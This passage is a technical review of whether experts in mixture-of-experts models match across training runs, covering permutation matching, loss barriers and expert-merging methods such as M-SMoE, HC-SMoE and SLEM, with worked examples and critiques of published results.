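Crisostomi and colleagues measured this effect in the hidden units of dense image networks. They used Git Re-Basin to reorder a model's units to match a second model, then a third, and then the original again. The final weights should have been at distance zero from the original ones, but the distance was about 41 for all three starting models. With two models, matching A to B and then B to A doesn't always restore the original order either. For experts, a single table of scores gives the same best pairs in both directions unless there are ties. But a score that tests expert $j$ on the tokens of expert $i$ produces a different table for each direction, so the best pairs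 may differ.

Cycle-consistent matching prevents contradictions by matching every model to a common list of positions, which Crisostomi and colleagues call the universe. If $P^A$ is the permutation that takes the universe's order to A's, its transpose takes A's order back to the universe's. The match from A to B is then $P^B (P^A)^\top$, and going around the circle cancels every step:

$$P^A (P^C)^\top \; P^C (P^B)^\top \; P^B (P^A)^\top = I$$

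The method chooses all these permutations together so that the total similarity over all pairs of models is high. In the small example, pairing equal numbers throughout gives a total of 4.4, while the three contradictory assignments add up to 4.6, so requiring consistency lowers the total by 0.2. With many experts, no known fast algorithm always finds the best consistent matching. Crisostomi and colleagues use an algorithm that improves all the permutations step by step. On their networks, it reduced the distance after a full circle from about 41 to zero.

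A simpler way to get consistency is to match every model to one reference. Verma and colleagues do this when they merge several feed-forward layers, aligning each one to the first. The result depends on which model is the reference, because this method ignores the scores between the other models. In the example, using B as the reference gives the best total, 4.4, while A gives 3.6 and C gives 3.2.

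Both methods guarantee consistency even if the models have nothing in common, so it helps to count the contradictions in the pairwise matches first. If the matchings were unrelated, an average of only one expert per layer would return to its own number after following the matches through all three models and back to the first. If 50 of 64 do, the three tables support each other, and the remaining 14 are the ones to examine for splits or missing partners. Experts can also return for a trivial reason. If a measure merely ranks each model's experts by how busy they are and pairs those of equal rank, every expert returns to its own number.

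## Do separate training runs produce the same experts?

An assignment algorithm will pair up experts from any two models, so a pairing doesn't show that the experts correspond. This matters most for separate training runs, where any correspondence has to come from training itself, for example because the same data tend to produce the same division of labour. A common test is to average the two models' weights. If two experts do the same job in the same way, an expert with their averaged weights should be able to do it too.

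### The loss barrier

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two models and $L$ the loss on test data. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss, above the straight line between the endpoint losses, on the way from one model to the other:

$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \leq t \leq 1} \left[ L\big(t\,\theta_A + (1-t)\,\theta_B\big) - \big(t\,L(\theta_A) + (1-t)\,L(\theta_B)\big) \right]$$

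If the endpoints have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 2.6, the rise at that point is 0.5 above the endpoints' average of 2.1. Two models with a barrier close to zero are linearly mode connected. If the barrier gets close to zero only after reordering parts of one model, they are linearly mode connected up to permutation.

The order of the experts alone can create a barrier, as it does between the two-expert layer from the beginning and its swapped copy. If each network is a single matrix, the layer halfway between them outputs $(5, 5)$ for the token $(2, 1)$ instead of $(7.3, 2.7)$. If the loss is the squared distance from the original output, it is zero at both endpoints and the barrier is 10.7.

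The idea comes from work on ordinary networks. As Ito, Yamada and Kumagai recount in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2025), Entezari and colleagues conjectured that two trained networks usually have a small barrier between them once their hidden units are put in the right order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) provided three practical ways to look for that order. Weight matching chooses the order that brings the two sets of weights closest together, activation matching does the same for the units' activations, and the straight-through estimator searches directly for an order that gives the averaged model a low loss. With such methods, researchers found near-zero barriers between separately trained image networks, more easily in wide networks.

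### New experts in a frozen transformer

Tran and colleagues extended this test to mixtures of experts. They took pretrained transformers and replaced the feed-forward network in the first layer, the last layer or every layer with a mixture of randomly initialised experts. They froze the remaining weights and trained the mixtures several times, each time with a different random seed.

The models were vision transformers trained on image datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, and 12-layer GPT-2 models trained on the text datasets WikiText-103 and One Billion Word. Each expert had the same shape as the feed-forward network it replaced, and each layer had 2 to 16 experts. Three kinds of layer were tested. The first ran every expert on every token, the second selected two experts for each token, and the third selected two and added a shared expert. For each pair of trained models, Tran and colleagues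 matched the experts, aligned the hidden units within each matched pair of experts, and measured the test loss at 25 points along the line between the two models' weights.

They report low-loss paths in all these settings when only the first layer is replaced. The effect was weaker in the last layer, which they attribute to that layer's smaller influence on the model. Replacing every layer is a harder test. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over six pairs from four trained models.

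| Data and kind of layer | Experts | Endpoint loss | Barrier without matching | Barrier with matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all experts run | 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 (6 layers), all experts run | 4 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.054 |
| CIFAR-100, two selected | 8 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.027 |
| One Billion Word, all experts run | 8 | 3.41 | 4.56 | 0.93 |
| One Billion Word, two selected | 16 | 3.41 | 4.92 | 0.99 |
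| One Billion Word, two selected and one shared | 16 | 3.38 | 6.24 | 0.73 |

Matching removed 87% to 92% of the barrier on images and 70% to 88% on text, but the remaining barrier can still be large. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, the eight-expert language models have a perplexity of about 30. At the worst point between them, it would be about 77 with matching and 2,900 without.

Tran and colleagues conclude that linear mode connectivity persists in all cases. That is fair for the image models, where the remaining barrier costs about two percentage points of accuracy or less. For the language models with every layer replaced, however, the barriers range from 0.57 to 1.17, well above zero. In two of the three kinds of layer, the barrier also grew steadily with the number of experts. It rose from 0.57 with two experts to 0.93 with eight when every expert runs, and from 0.72 with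 four to 0.99 with sixteen when the router selects two. With a shared expert, it rose from 0.64 with four to 1.17 with eight, then fell to 0.73 with sixteen. These results are therefore hard to extrapolate to layers with 64 or 256 experts.

### All 24 orders of four experts

These reductions combine two effects, because the procedure reorders both the experts and their hidden units. To isolate the effect of expert order, Tran and colleagues used vision transformers with a single mixture of four experts. They ranked all 24 expert orders by the loss barrier after aligning the hidden units, then recorded the rank of the order each matching method produced. A random choice would have an average rank of 12.5. Each figure below is an average over ten pairs of models.

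| Layer replaced | CIFAR-10, by expert weights | CIFAR-10, by router rows | CIFAR-100, by expert weights | CIFAR-100, by router rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

The ten pairs come from only five models, so they aren't quite independent. If they were, an average of 4.6 would be more than three standard deviations below chance, and the other averages would be even further below. The two methods use only the weights, so they could not select an order for its low barrier. This is good evidence that the experts of different runs correspond in some way. A language experiment on One Billion Word also supports this, since aligning hidden units without first matching the experts consistently gave higher barriers than the full procedure.

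The ranks are weaker evidence that individual experts match. In layer 8 on CIFAR-10, router matching had an average rank of 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Since ranks are whole numbers, the ten must be nine 3s and one 2, so the method never chose the order with the lowest barrier. Matching by expert weights never chose it there either, ranking third seven times and second three times.

When matching missed the best order, the barrier exceeded the lowest one by at most 3.5% of the gap between the lowest barrier and the barrier without matching. In layer 12 the excess was about 0.1% of that gap. Several orders must therefore interpolate almost equally well, although a poor one does badly. Any two different orders of four experts pair at least two of them differently, so these near-ties leave open which pairs are right. Knowing how often router rows and expert weights select the same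 order would help, because two random orders of four experts match only one time in 24.

### What the runs had in common

These runs were only partly separate. When the mixture replaces the first feed-forward network, the embeddings and the attention below it are frozen, so the experts in every run receive exactly the same hidden state for a given token. The frozen layers above it also process the mixture's output in the same way in every run. Both sets of experts are therefore trained on the same problem in the same coordinates. When every feed-forward network is replaced, the inputs to later mixtures depend on the earlier ones, but the attention weights still keep the coordinates fixed.

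The result is closer to fitting the same data twice than to pretraining two models. Unlike the experts of the two DeepSeek models in the Chimera, these experts have no common ancestor, but the rest of the network does. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) cites the experiments for the broader claim that independently trained mixtures of the same architecture end up in the same low-loss region. The experiments don't justify that generalisation, because the trunk was frozen.

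Tran and colleagues also describe the experts' starting weights inconsistently. They call the models independently initialised in the main text, but write in an appendix that the models started from identical random weights. The barriers fit the first description better. If corresponding experts had started with the same weights and stayed close to them, matching would not have reordered the experts and could hardly have cut the barrier to a tenth.

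Two models pretrained from scratch would also have trunks in different coordinates. One would first have to estimate the rotation between the trunks, as Theus and colleagues do, apply it to all router rows and expert matrices, and then match the experts and align their units. The experiments with a frozen trunk skip the first step, so they don't show how well the rotation could be estimated.

### From a low barrier to the same experts

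The inference from interpolation to correspondence runs as follows:

1. After matching, the model halfway between A and B has a low loss.
2. Each expert in that model is the average of an expert from A and its partner from B.
3. An average of two unrelated networks would do neither network's job.
4. So the partners do the same job.

Step 3 assumes that the job matters to the loss. In a separate experiment, Tran and colleagues reinitialised one ordinary feed-forward layer in pretrained language models, fine-tuned the models with different seeds and data orders, and interpolated between them without aligning them. The barriers were 0.0003 on DBPedia, 0.002 on IMDB reviews and 0.045 on Penn Treebank, where the fine-tuned loss was 4.46. They caution that the barriers may be low mainly because the model works well enough with the layer reinitialised. A low barrier after matching is therefore informative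 only if the barrier without matching is high, as it was when they replaced every layer.

The loss is also an average over the test data, so a few wrong pairs can have little effect on it. Suppose a layer has 64 experts with equal loads and selects one per token. If two of the experts are wrongly matched, they receive about 3% of the tokens. Even if averaging the mismatched pairs raised the loss on those tokens by 0.5, the overall loss would rise by only 0.016.

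A high barrier doesn't show that the experts compute different functions. They may compute the same function with different hidden units, in which case averaging their weights could produce a network that computes something else. Zhu and colleagues found almost no correspondence between individual units in two separately trained language models, so this is a realistic possibility.

#### A low barrier without matching units

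Even when matching lowers a high barrier, the matched parts may not be similar. Ito and colleagues trained small image networks from different seeds and compared weight matching with the straight-through estimator, which looks for an order of the parts that directly lowers the averaged model's loss. They also matched two models, B and C, to a third model, A, and averaged B and C. In the table, a negative barrier means the averaged model has a lower loss than the models it came from.

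| Network and data | Method | Barrier, A and B | Fall in distance between A and B | Barrier, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Weight matching | 0.04 | 6.6% | 0.14 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | Straight-through estimator | 0.06 | None | 2.17 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weight matching | 0.17 | 7.0% | 0.29 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Straight-through estimator | 0.12 | None | 1.69 |
| Small dense network, Fashion-MNIST | Weight matching | −0.18 | 17.9% | −0.17 |
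| Small dense network, Fashion-MNIST | Straight-through estimator | −0.34 | 2.9% | 0.02 |

Both methods gave low barriers between A and B. But on CIFAR-10, the orders from the straight-through estimator did not give a low barrier between B and C. If the estimator had matched the units in B and C to their true counterparts in A, then units matched to the same unit in A would also have been counterparts of each other. Instead, it had found an order that happened to work for one particular pair of models. There are so many possible orders that a search guided by the loss can find one that gives a low barrier without matching units that really correspond.

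This objection is weaker against the ranking of the 24 expert orders, because Tran and colleagues matched experts and units by their weights. With their data, they could run the same check with three models by matching two of them to a third and then measuring the barrier between those two, without matching them to each other.

#### What weight matching aligns

The fall in distance in the table is surprisingly small. Weight matching brought the networks at most about 20% closer, even in the easiest case, a small network for MNIST. Ito and colleagues therefore looked for another explanation for the low barriers, using the singular value decomposition. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

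$$W = \sum_i s_i \, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $s_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. Networks from different seeds had almost the same singular values but different directions. Reordering units changes the directions but not the singular values. Ito and colleagues show that weight matching favours orders that align the directions with the largest singular values, since these contribute most to the distance.

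Suppose two unrelated matrices each have one direction with a strength of 5 and 100 directions with a strength of 1. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2 \times 125} = 15.8$. Aligning only the strong direction reduces the distance to $\sqrt{2 \times 100} = 14.1$, a fall of 11%. But if most inputs lie along the strong direction, the two matrices now produce nearly the same outputs. Ito and colleagues found that the inputs to hidden layers lie mainly along the strong directions if the network is wide enough.

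A successful match by weights therefore shows that two experts agree in what they mainly do to typical inputs, but not that they agree unit by unit. In a frozen trunk, all experts of a layer also receive hidden states with the same dominant directions, so even badly matched experts may align to some extent. The comparison of all 24 orders accounts for this, because each order gets the same alignment of units afterwards. Alignment is also harder in current language models, because it works best in wide networks and their experts tend to be small. The experts in the ImageNet experiments of Tran and colleagues had 3,072 hidden units each, three times as many as in OLMoE.

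### Experts that specialise by teacher

Another way to compare runs is to check whether the same specialities appear. In *PRISM*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer (the student) to imitate three existing models (the teachers): CLIP, which relates images to text; DINOv2, which represents fine visual detail; and SAM, which outlines objects. Four of the student's layers each contain a mixture of one shared expert and 15 routed experts, and the router selects three of the routed experts for each image patch. A dense network runs alongside each mixture.

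Tang and colleagues counted how often each teacher used each expert. They repeated the training with other seeds and used the Hungarian algorithm to match each run's experts to those of the first. They report the same general pattern in every run. Different teachers used clearly different groups of experts in the early and middle layers but shared more experts in the deepest layer.

The training objective accounts for much of this pattern. At each step, the program picks a teacher at random and gives its identity $c$ to the router, which reads a modified version of the patch vector $x$:

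$$\hat{x} = (1 + \gamma(c)) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(x) + \beta(c)$$

The learned vectors $\gamma(c)$ and $\beta(c)$ scale and shift the input differently for each teacher, so the router can send the same patch to different experts depending on which teacher the student is imitating. All seeds use the same three teachers, whose targets partly conflict. By the middle of training, the router chose entirely different experts for the two teachers in 7 of 12 combinations of layer and teacher pair. A language model trained only to predict text receives no label comparable to the teacher's identity.

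The comparison also describes each expert by only three numbers, one per teacher. If each teacher has five experts to itself in both runs, any of a teacher's experts in one run can be paired equally well with any of its experts in the other. This leaves $(5!)^3$, or about 1.7 million, equally good matchings out of 1.3 trillion. Swapping the labels of the teachers CLIP and SAM in one run wouldn't make the fit any worse, because the algorithm would pair the experts differently.

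Tang and colleagues show the aligned patterns as heatmaps but don't give a number for the agreement or a chance level. Their result is reasonable evidence that groups of experts for each teacher form again in new runs. To test whether individual experts also form again, one could match experts by teacher as before, then check whether the paired experts receive the same patches on images processed for a single teacher.

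### A language model pretrained from two seeds

Ternovtsii and Bilak compare experts from language models that share no trained weights. They trained models with about 80 million parameters on WikiText-103, for 1.64 billion tokens each. Every layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert is a single hidden unit with one vector that reads the hidden state and one that writes to it. The router maps the hidden state into 64 dimensions and selects the experts whose learned vectors are closest to the result in direction.

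Ternovtsii and Bilak mainly asked whether the pattern of routing affects quality. They compared five variants that differed, for example, in whether a token visits twelve experts at once or four experts three times in succession. They trained each variant from three different seeds, and all 15 runs ended with a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72. In statistical tests, every pair of variants was equivalent within a margin of about 1. They call this equifinality, the tendency to reach the same end by different paths. The experts did contribute to quality, since disabling them all in the twelve-at-once model raised its perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5.

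Models can perform equally well even when they route tokens quite differently. Two runs with the same loss or benchmark scores may contain different experts, so equal quality is no evidence that their experts match.

To compare the experts themselves, Ternovtsii and Bilak took two seeds of the same variant and looked for each expert's best partner in the other model. They used two scores, for two of the variants:

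| Score | Average for the best partner | Chance level according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between writing vectors | 0.107 in both variants | 0.116 |
| Overlap of the 20 words each expert most promotes (Jaccard) | 0.15 and 0.13 | 0.0003 |

One paper concludes that the experts took on overlapping functions with entirely different weights, and that the overlap of words is about 500 times what chance would produce. Both parts of this conclusion are doubtful.

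The cosines don't show whether the weights differ in any meaningful way, because the two models have separate trunks and nothing in the method described puts them in the same coordinates. If one model were an exact copy of the other with a randomly rotated trunk, the cosines would still be at chance level. A more exact calculation puts that level at about 0.107, which matches the observed value. Because the models have the same vocabulary, one could estimate the rotation by aligning their word vectors, apply it, and repeat the comparison.

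Word overlap does not depend on the coordinates, because it compares the words that each expert makes more likely. But the chance level of 0.0003 applies to a single random pair, while the observed value is for the best of 1,024 candidates. Two random lists of 20 words from a vocabulary of 32,000 share a word in about 1.2% of cases. With 1,024 random candidates, nearly every expert would have one that shares a word, and some would have one that shares two, so the average score for the best partner would be about 0.028. The observed scores are about five times this average and about 500 times the single-pair chance level.

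Words that appear on many experts' lists would raise the chance level further. One could measure that level by matching experts between different layers or by shuffling the words within each frequency band. Still, a fivefold excess over chance suggests some real resemblance. An average score of 0.15 corresponds to about five shared words out of 20, so the best partners are only loosely related. Several experts can also have the same best partner, so the matches are not one-to-one.

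A single hidden unit is also a very small expert, so this result doesn't transfer directly to experts with a thousand units. Neither Ternovtsii and Bilak nor Tran and colleagues pretrained a full-size mixture-of-experts language model twice and matched the experts from the two runs one to one. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a second OLMoE, trained from a new seed, would also have an expert for geographic terms, let alone the same 64 experts in a different order.

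A good experiment would train several copies of a model like OLMoE on the same data from different seeds. One could then align their trunks, match experts once by shared tokens and once by outputs, and count how often the two matchings agree. Some runs should use the same seed for the weights but a different data order, to show how much of any difference comes from the starting weights.

### Fixing the roles in advance

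Anyone who needs matching experts in future runs can assign them roles before training. Hash routing does this with a fixed rule in place of a learned router. For example, a layer with 64 experts could divide each token's vocabulary number by 64 and send the token to the expert whose number is the remainder. Token 107 would then go to expert 43 in every run. DEMix, as Ternovtsii and Bilak describe it, routes by the text's domain label, so each expert's number corresponds to a domain.

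In one test of hash routing, the rule assigned tokens to experts by their position in the text. The model reached a perplexity of 36.04, compared with 33.93 for the best run with a learned cosine router. Under this rule, experts with the same number receive tokens from the same positions in every run, so they match perfectly by tokens. But the experts' roles may differ little, since any word can appear at any position. Experts with the same number would then be no more alike in function than experts with different numbers. A rule based on the word itself would tie experts more closely to content.

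In Ternovtsii and Bilak's single run with a frozen random router, perplexity was 35.03, so the experts adapted well to a division of tokens that nobody had designed. But such a router fixes the experts' roles across runs only if the runs share both the frozen weights and the coordinates of their trunks, as they do in the experiments with a frozen transformer. The trunks' coordinates matter because the router's input is the hidden state, which depends on the run. With frozen rows of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a token with hidden state $(2, 1)$ goes to expert 1. In a run whose trunk is rotated by 90 degrees, the same token has hidden state $(-1, 2)$ and goes to expert 2.

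Another option is to copy the routing of a trained model. Ternovtsii and Bilak mention a method called Grouter, which extracts the routing structure of a trained mixture and uses it as a frozen router in a new model. If two new models both reproduced the original's routing choices on the same text, their experts would have the original's numbering and could be compared by index.

One can also constrain the weights so that swapping two experts violates the constraint, for example by fixing the first entry of each router row at a different value. But the fixed entries may have little effect on the router's scores, in which case different runs could still put similar experts at different positions.

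Stronger constraints can fail for another reason. Suppose expert 1 may read only the first half of the hidden state and expert 2 only the second half. A run could swap the two halves of its trunk along with the two experts and still satisfy the constraint. Experts of different sizes avoid this, because no reordering or rotation turns an expert with 500 hidden units into one with 2,000. Their sizes would identify them in every run, but training would still determine which tokens the large expert gets. Comparing the runs' routing by expert index would show whether it gets the same tokens each time.

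## What merging experts shows about their likeness

Averaging weights also tests how alike the experts within a single model are. Expert merging replaces several experts with one whose weights combine theirs. Developers do this to save memory, since a mixture has to keep all its experts in memory even though each token uses only a few. The reasoning is the same as for separate runs, but averaging is easier here because all experts in a layer read the same hidden state in the same coordinates. Only their hidden units still need to be put in matching order.

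### Averaging two copies of one function

An expert with two hidden units and ReLU could use unit 1 to copy the first entry of $h$ to the output if that entry is positive, and unit 2 to do the same for the second entry. A second expert with these units in the opposite order gives the same output as the first for every token. Averaging the two experts position by position gives both units input weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$ and output weights of $(0.5, 0.5)$.

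| Token | Output of either expert | Average without alignment | Average with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both experts distinguish the first two tokens, but their average does not.

The damage from averaging grows with the number of experts. Suppose we average $n$ copies of an expert, each with its units in a different random order, and ignore the activation function. Multiplying the averaged input and output matrices gives $n^2$ terms, each with a weight of $1/n^2$. In $n$ of these terms, both matrices come from the same copy, so together they preserve $1/n$ of the expert's function. The other terms join unrelated units and add noise. A gated expert multiplies three matrices, so only $1/n^2$ of its function survives, or a sixteenth for four copies.

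### Grouping by router scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Merge, Then Compress*, introduced an early merging method called M-SMoE. It works like this:

1. Run a sample of the training data through the model, recording all router scores and how often each expert is used.
2. Align the hidden units of every expert with those of the first expert in its layer, using weight matching.
3. Divide each expert's count by that of the busiest expert in its layer, and select the highest results across all layers. These are the dominant experts. A layer that uses its experts evenly keeps more of them.
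4. Assign every other expert to the dominant expert in its layer with the most similar router scores, measured by cosine over the sample.
5. Average the weights in each group, weighting each expert by its frequency of use $\alpha_i$:

$$E_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i E_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

The main test used switch-base-32, a language model with 2 billion parameters and 32 experts in each of its 12 mixture layers. Li and colleagues kept the first mixture layer unchanged and merged the experts in the others down to an average of eight per layer, which reduced the model to 733 million parameters. They then fine-tuned the merged model on each task while training it to imitate the full model's outputs (distillation). On eight tasks, the merged model scored within 1.3 points of the full model, and it scored slightly higher on three.

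The next table shows the results on four of the tasks when they changed one part of the method. In the last row, they deleted the non-dominant experts instead of merging them.

| Version | MultiRC | COPA | MRPC | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 76.19 | 68.00 | 90.20 | 65.39 |
| M-SMoE | 75.57 | 68.00 | 90.69 | 65.66 |
| Without alignment | 74.84 | 66.00 | 89.95 | 64.73 |
| Random groups | 74.69 | 62.00 | 89.95 | 64.97 |
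| Without distillation | 74.77 | 64.00 | 89.22 | 63.25 |
| Deletion | 75.13 | 63.00 | 88.97 | 64.80 |

Aligning experts before averaging them helped on all four tasks, but only by 0.7 to 2 points. That gain is surprisingly small if the roughly four experts in each group shared a function that averaging without alignment would destroy. Fine-tuning probably repaired most of the damage before the evaluation.

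The same repair makes the comparison of similarity measures hard to interpret. Router scores did best among the eight options Li and colleagues tried, but random grouping was less than a point behind on three of the four tasks. Comparing router rows instead of scores did worse than random grouping on COPA and MRPC. Since deletion also worked fairly well, the results mainly show that a model fine-tuned for one narrow task needs few experts, and they provide little evidence about whether the merged experts were alike.

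### Grouping by outputs

Merging experts without fine-tuning is a harder test of their likeness. *Retraining-Free Merging of Sparse MoE via Hierarchical Clustering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HC-SMoE. The method runs 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens of web text through every expert and averages each expert's outputs into one vector. Starting with each expert in its own cluster, it repeatedly joins the two clusters whose members' vectors are closest on average, until the desired number of clusters is left. It then averages the weights of the experts in each cluster, giving more weight to experts that are used more often. The router stays the same, but tokens it would have sent to any member of a cluster now go to the merged expert.

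The scores below are averages over eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Chen and colleagues ran M-SMoE without its fine-tuning. The last column gives the best of three pruning methods, which delete experts instead of merging them.

| Model | Experts per layer | Original | HC-SMoE | M-SMoE | Best pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 to 45 | 60.1 | 57.2 | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 to 30 | 60.1 | 52.2 | 32.2 | 45.3 |
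| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 to 6 | 67.5 | 64.3 | 41.6 | 63.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 to 4 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 32.5 | 57.3 |

Without repair, grouping matters a lot. Chen and colleagues also kept M-SMoE's one-pass grouping and changed only the similarity measure. With Mixtral reduced to four experts, grouping by router scores, the best measure in *Merge, Then Compress*, gave 32.5, compared with 55.4 for weights and 56.5 for outputs.

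The ranking of likeness measures also depends on how the distance between clusters is defined. On Qwen1.5-MoE with 45 experts, using the average distance between the members of two clusters, clustering by expert outputs gave a score of 54.6 over four benchmarks, and clustering by router scores gave 31.5. Using the distance between the two most distant members, outputs gave 39.1 and router scores gave 53.0. A single ablation is therefore not enough to show that one measure of likeness is better than another.

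Averaging the outputs over all tokens also discards most of what an expert does. If one expert outputs 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and another does the reverse, both average zero on a text with as many nouns as verbs, so HC-SMoE would measure them as identical.

Once the clusters were fixed, the method used to merge their experts hardly mattered. An average weighted by how often each expert was used, an equal average and a third method based on correlated features scored within 0.4 points of one another. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the functional similarity of experts in the same cluster. The small gap could also mean that the merged experts contributed little to begin with.

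### Bargaining, corrections and learned codes

Later methods depart further from a plain average. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, don't divide the experts into groups at all. Their method, NAMEx, has a base expert $E_m$ and treats the difference $\tau_i = E_i - E_m$ as the direction in which expert $i$ pulls it. The base moves along $\sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$, where the positive weights solve, for every $i$:

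$$\alpha_i \sum_j \alpha_j \, (\tau_i \cdot \tau_j) = 1$$

This is John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem in which each side's gain is how closely the chosen direction agrees with its own. Suppose there are three differences of length 1, two of them identical and the third at right angles to them. Plain averaging gives the shared direction twice the weight of the other. Solving the equation gives the three differences weights of 0.71, 0.71 and 1, so the shared direction gets only 1.41 times the weight of the other. NAMEx thus uses similarity to keep near-duplicates from dominating. It doesn't test whether experts are interchangeable, because the layer still needs all of them to add their individual differences back to the base according to the router's weights.

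Chakrabarti, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Mutating Expert Compression*, keep every expert in a cheaper form. Their method, LorExperts, stores the busiest expert in each cluster exactly and approximates each other member by a correction to it:

$$W_{\text{member}} \approx W_{\text{dominant}} + BA$$

The product $BA$ has rank 64, so $B$ and $A$ together take up about 11% of the space of a full matrix in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method aligns the hidden units before it computes the correction, and does not change the router.

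One might expect this to work because the members resemble the dominant expert, but Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that experts are nearly orthogonal. In five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they compared how often pairs of experts fire together with how similar their weights are. The correlation was 0.09 to 0.21 for the gate matrices and at most 0.03 in size for the others. They conclude that experts that fire together respond to similar contexts but compute different things. (Low cosines alone would be weak evidence, since two copies of one expert with shuffled units would have them too.)

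If two matrices of length 1 are orthogonal, their difference has a squared length of 2. In this model, the best rank-64 approximation of an expert's matrix captures 26% of its squared length. If that also held for the difference, the remaining error would be 1.48, which is larger than the error of 1 from replacing the member with zeros. Alignment and a later refinement of the corrections should reduce the error, but similarity to the dominant expert can't explain much of the method's success. A better explanation is that the method keeps about half of the experts exactly and favours busy ones. On one text dataset, the 64 busiest of the 128 experts in a layer received 94.5% of all selections.

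The ablation fits this explanation. At about 50% compression, clusters based on weights scored 42.4 on the knowledge test MMLU, and those based on joint selection scored 54.1. Keeping eight more experts intact raised the weight-based version to 53.7 and put it ahead of the joint-selection version on the other four benchmarks. The variant that Chakrabarti and colleagues recommend, which combines joint selection across subjects, scored 54.9 at 41% compression but only 46.0 at 51%. Which experts stayed intact seems to have mattered at least as much as the similarity measure.

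*SLEM* (Kim, Soro and colleagues, 2026) averages experts in a learned space, without using any text. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into codes and reconstructs it, on the model's expert weights. Each hidden unit gets three codes of length 1, one each for its gate row, up row and down column. SLEM pairs experts by the average cosine between all their units' codes, aligns the units, and interpolates the codes along an arc. Units that matter more to the strongest directions of an expert's matrices get more weight. SLEM then decodes the result into a merged expert.

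Because the codes have length 1, the average cosine over all pairs of units equals the dot product of the two experts' average codes. Two experts with quite different units can therefore score well if their average codes are similar.

The table gives average scores on two mathematics and two coding benchmarks, after removing 12.5% or 25% of the experts.

| Model | Original | HC-SMoE, 12.5% | SLEM, 12.5% | HC-SMoE, 25% | SLEM, 25% |
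|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 67.6 | 54.0 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 56.7 |
| OLMoE (January 2025, instruct) | 39.2 | 22.3 | 29.7 | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 82.1 | 65.8 | 74.8 | 45.6 | 53.8 |

HC-SMoE was the better of the two merging methods for OLMoE and ERNIE on multiple-choice tests. Either method makes OLMoE much worse, so not many of its experts can be close substitutes for each other.

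Merging the codes always beat merging the weights directly when both used the same random pairs and equal weights. Random pairs have no special likeness, so this advantage comes from how SLEM combines experts. SLEM can also pair experts from different layers. Restricting it to pairs within a layer lowered the 25% score from 56.7 to 54.6 for LFM2 and from 53.8 to 47.2 for ERNIE. Experts in different layers receive different hidden states, and no router chooses between them, so merging well is little evidence that they are the same expert.

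| Method | How it groups experts | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|
| M-SMoE | Router scores on a sample of text | Average of aligned weights, by use |
| HC-SMoE | Average outputs | Average of weights, by use |
| NAMEx | No groups | Base expert moved by bargaining weights |
| LorExperts | Weights or joint selection | Exact dominant expert plus low-rank corrections |
| SLEM | Learned codes of hidden units, in pairs | Interpolated codes, decoded into weights |

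### Merging against pruning

In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) argue that merging is inherently flawed because the router can weight two separate experts differently for each token, but can set only one weight for a merged expert.

Suppose experts $i$ and $j$ output $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. For one token their gate weights are 0.4 and 0.1, so together they contribute $(4, 1)$. For another token the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and they contribute $(1, 4)$. A merged expert that outputs the average, $(5, 5)$, gets the summed weight of 0.5 both times and contributes $(2.5, 2.5)$. The squared error is 4.5 for each token. In general, if the merged expert is a fixed blend with a share $\alpha$ of expert $i$, the expected error is:

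$$\mathbb{E}\left[ (g_i + g_j)^2 \, (r - \alpha)^2 \, \lVert E_i(h) - E_j(h) \rVert^2 \right], \qquad r = \frac{g_i}{g_i + g_j}$$

The error disappears only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same ratio or if their outputs are the same. Deleting expert $j$ also causes errors, but only for tokens that would have gone to $j$, and the router still controls every remaining expert separately.

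In a layer that selects 8 of 128 experts, two unrelated experts are rarely selected together. Of the tokens that reach at least one of them, about 97% reach only one. Most of the damage from merging therefore comes from applying a blend of both experts to tokens that would have used only one. The amount of damage depends on how different the experts are, so a large loss after merging is some evidence that they differ, provided that their units were aligned.

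The error that Lasby and colleagues call irreducible is irreducible only for a fixed blend. The ratio $r$ is a function of $h$, which is also the merged expert's input, so with enough capacity and training the merged expert could learn the changing mixture. This may partly explain why M-SMoE works better with fine-tuning than without.

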